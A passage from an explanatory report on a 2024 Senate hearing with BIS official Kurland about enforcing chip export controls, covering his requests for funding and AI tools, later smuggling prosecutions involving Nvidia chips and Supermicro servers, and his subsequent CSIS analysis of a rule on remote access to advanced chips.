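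Blumenthal was courteous to Kurland and said he had no doubt that Kurland was doing his job, but he was harder on the agency by the end of the year. On December 18, 2024, the majority staff of his investigations subcommittee released a report that found BIS's enforcement of the chip controls on Russia "inadequate", according to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

### Rosen on AI tools, and the case for more money

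Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked how AI could help enforcement. Kurland said it could pull together classified, public and government data for an analyst, who could use it to open an investigation. But BIS could not afford to use AI in that way. It was running a pilot with money from outside its regular budget and had asked Congress for $3 million for fiscal year 2025 to keep the pilot going. Kurland called that sum a "down payment". He also cited a CSIS study to support the case for better computer systems, nearly two years before he joined the think tank.

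Kurland returned to the subject of resources several times. He said extra money for Ukraine had paid for more analysts, who found more violations, and for a one-year post in Taiwan that BIS wanted to make permanent. He had visited the month before. Taiwan had recently put controls on 77 kinds of machine tools after reports that Russian weapons makers were using Taiwanese ones.

Agency witnesses often ask for money, and Kurland had an obvious interest in doing so, but 200 people is a small staff for the work he described. Congress and the Trump administration have since moved to give the agency more resources. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Congress had approved an extra $44 million for BIS, with provisions for officers in Taiwan and Finland. The Trump administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal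 year 2027.

Kurland told Hassan that BIS had no trouble conducting end-use checks "anywhere around the globe". That is hard to reconcile with his written statement, which reported that BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Under the 2022 policy, BIS can take that step when a check remains undone. His claim is more plausible for China, where the policy had ended a period of more than two years without any checks.

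Kurland also answered senators' follow-up questions in writing. Those answers are in the appendix to the printed record, which the plain-text edition leaves out.

### Smuggling cases since the hearing

Later cases suggest that Romney was right to worry. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Gerut also describes a Florida case in which, according to prosecutors, 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, months after Kurland testified. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company owner, and *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) adds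 evidence about buyers already under restrictions. Law enforcement did stop two other shipments in the Florida case, and one company's compliance checks blocked an alleged $170 million order for servers. Prosecutions reveal only the schemes that investigators found, so they don't establish what share of the chips gets through. But if the charges against Liaw are true, a single scheme could be worth more than eight times the Seagate fine. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling under Secretary Howard Lutnick.

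### Public statements after December 2025

Since leaving BIS, Kurland has spoken only for himself or his new employers. His first public comment was a short quotation in a promotional announcement by Beacon Global Strategies (2026) in January 2026. The CSIS analysis of November 18, 2026, on the new rule about remote access to advanced chips, is more substantial.

That rule deals with rented computing power, which barely came up at the 2024 hearing, where the senators focused on chips that cross borders. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, sold remote access to Chinese customers. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is striking because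 BIS normally writes export rules itself. Kurland had helped run its rule-writing side a year earlier.

Kurland's analysis came out three days after that release and considers what the rule means for industry and for competition with China, the policy questions he had declined to discuss as a witness. CSIS lists him as the author but presents the piece as a discussion among its experts, so some of the opinions in it may not be his. He is also an adviser at Beacon, whose export control practice serves companies that such rules affect.
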